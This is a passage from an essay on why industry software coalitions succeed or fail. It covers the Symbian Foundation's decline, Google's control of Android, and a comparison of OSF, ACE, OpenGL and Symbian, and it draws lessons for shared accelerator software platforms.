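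The foundation published the full code in February 2010, but it coordinated development and left most of the programming to its members, above all Nokia. That autumn, Samsung and Sony Ericsson announced they were giving up on Symbian. Nokia took back control and, in February 2011, chose Microsoft's Windows Phone for its future smartphones. The foundation closed two months later.

| Share of smartphone sales (Gartner) | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
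|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 63.5% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 37.6% |
| iPhone | 2.7% | 8.2% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| Android | None | 0.5% | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| BlackBerry | 9.6% | 16.6% | 19.9% | 16.0% |
| Windows Mobile | 12.0% | 11.8% | 8.7% | 4.2% |

Symbian's share was already falling before the foundation published any code, so opening the code can't have started the decline. Symbian's engineers had designed it for phones with keypads and very little memory. The iPhone, with its large touchscreen and, from 2008, its App Store, changed what customers and developers expected. BlackBerry and Windows Mobile each had a single owner, and both collapsed too. BlackBerry had less than 1% of the market by 2014. The change in the market therefore best explains Symbian's fall, though the divided interfaces and Nokia's slow development made it harder to respond.

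### Android and the uses of control

Android shows that phone companies were still willing to share an operating system. Google announced it in November 2007 with an alliance of 34 companies, and the first phone went on sale a year later. Most of the code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, but Google's engineers write most of it and Google decides when to publish each version.

Google also controls access to its app store and other services. To get them, a phone company has to pass Google's compatibility tests, and for years it also had to agree not to sell phones with incompatible versions of Android. Amazon could use the Android code for its tablets without Google's permission, but it had to build its own app store. These restrictions kept most Android phones compatible. They also protected Google's search business, and they were part of the reason the European Commission fined the company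 €4.34 billion in 2018.

Phone companies had reason to accept Google's control. Google made its money from advertising, so it wanted many companies to sell cheap, capable phones. But any improvement Samsung contributed to Symbian could help Nokia, a competitor that sold more phones than anyone else. A company that leads an open platform can therefore attract rival companies more easily if it doesn't sell the same product as they do. Open code gives them some protection if the platform leader's interests change, as Google's did when it began to sell its own phones.

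A software company could play a similar role for accelerators, but it would need something as valuable as Google's app store to keep chip companies from developing incompatible versions. PyTorch may come closest, because a chip that can't run it has few potential customers.

### What separates the losers from the winners

| | OSF | ACE | OpenGL | Symbian Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working version | IBM's Unix, then a university's core | MIPS's chips, but unfinished operating systems | SGI | Psion |
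| Main source of money | Nine sponsors | Each member | SGI, later the chip companies | Nokia |
| Existing programs and equipment | Many programs worked after recompiling | Intel programs didn't run directly on MIPS | Old OpenGL programs worked | Many programs needed changes |
| Large early buyer | None | None | None for games | Nokia |
| Incumbent needed | No | No | Yes, for good support in Windows | Symbian was the incumbent |
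| Time to a usable release | Over 2 years | Dissolved after about 1 year | Redesign abandoned after almost 2 years | About 20 months to publish the code |

The winning coalitions commonly had working code and money, but so did most of these losers. Members' alternatives to the coalition seem to have mattered more. IBM could return to its own Unix, Compaq to Intel's chips, Microsoft to Direct3D and Samsung to Android. The PC makers behind EISA had a much worse alternative: paying IBM for Micro Channel.

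IBM is a partial exception, since it supported Linux despite having its own Unix, but that Unix was a small part of its business. AMD, Google and Qualcomm are more like OSF's sponsors, because they can return to ROCm, XLA and Mojo if a common accelerator platform starts to favour another company's chips.
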